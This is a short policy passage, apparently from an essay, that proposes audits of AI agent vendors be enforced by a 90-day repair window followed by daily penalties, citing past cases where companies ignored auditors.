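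X and Pornhub could disregard their auditors because a bad report had no automatic consequence. For agents, a vendor that fails a step of the audit could have, say, 90 days to fix the problem before facing a daily penalty like the one France's CNIL threatened over cookies. During an open investigation, the auditor would still have to give an opinion and the vendor would still have to repair a broken revoke button.
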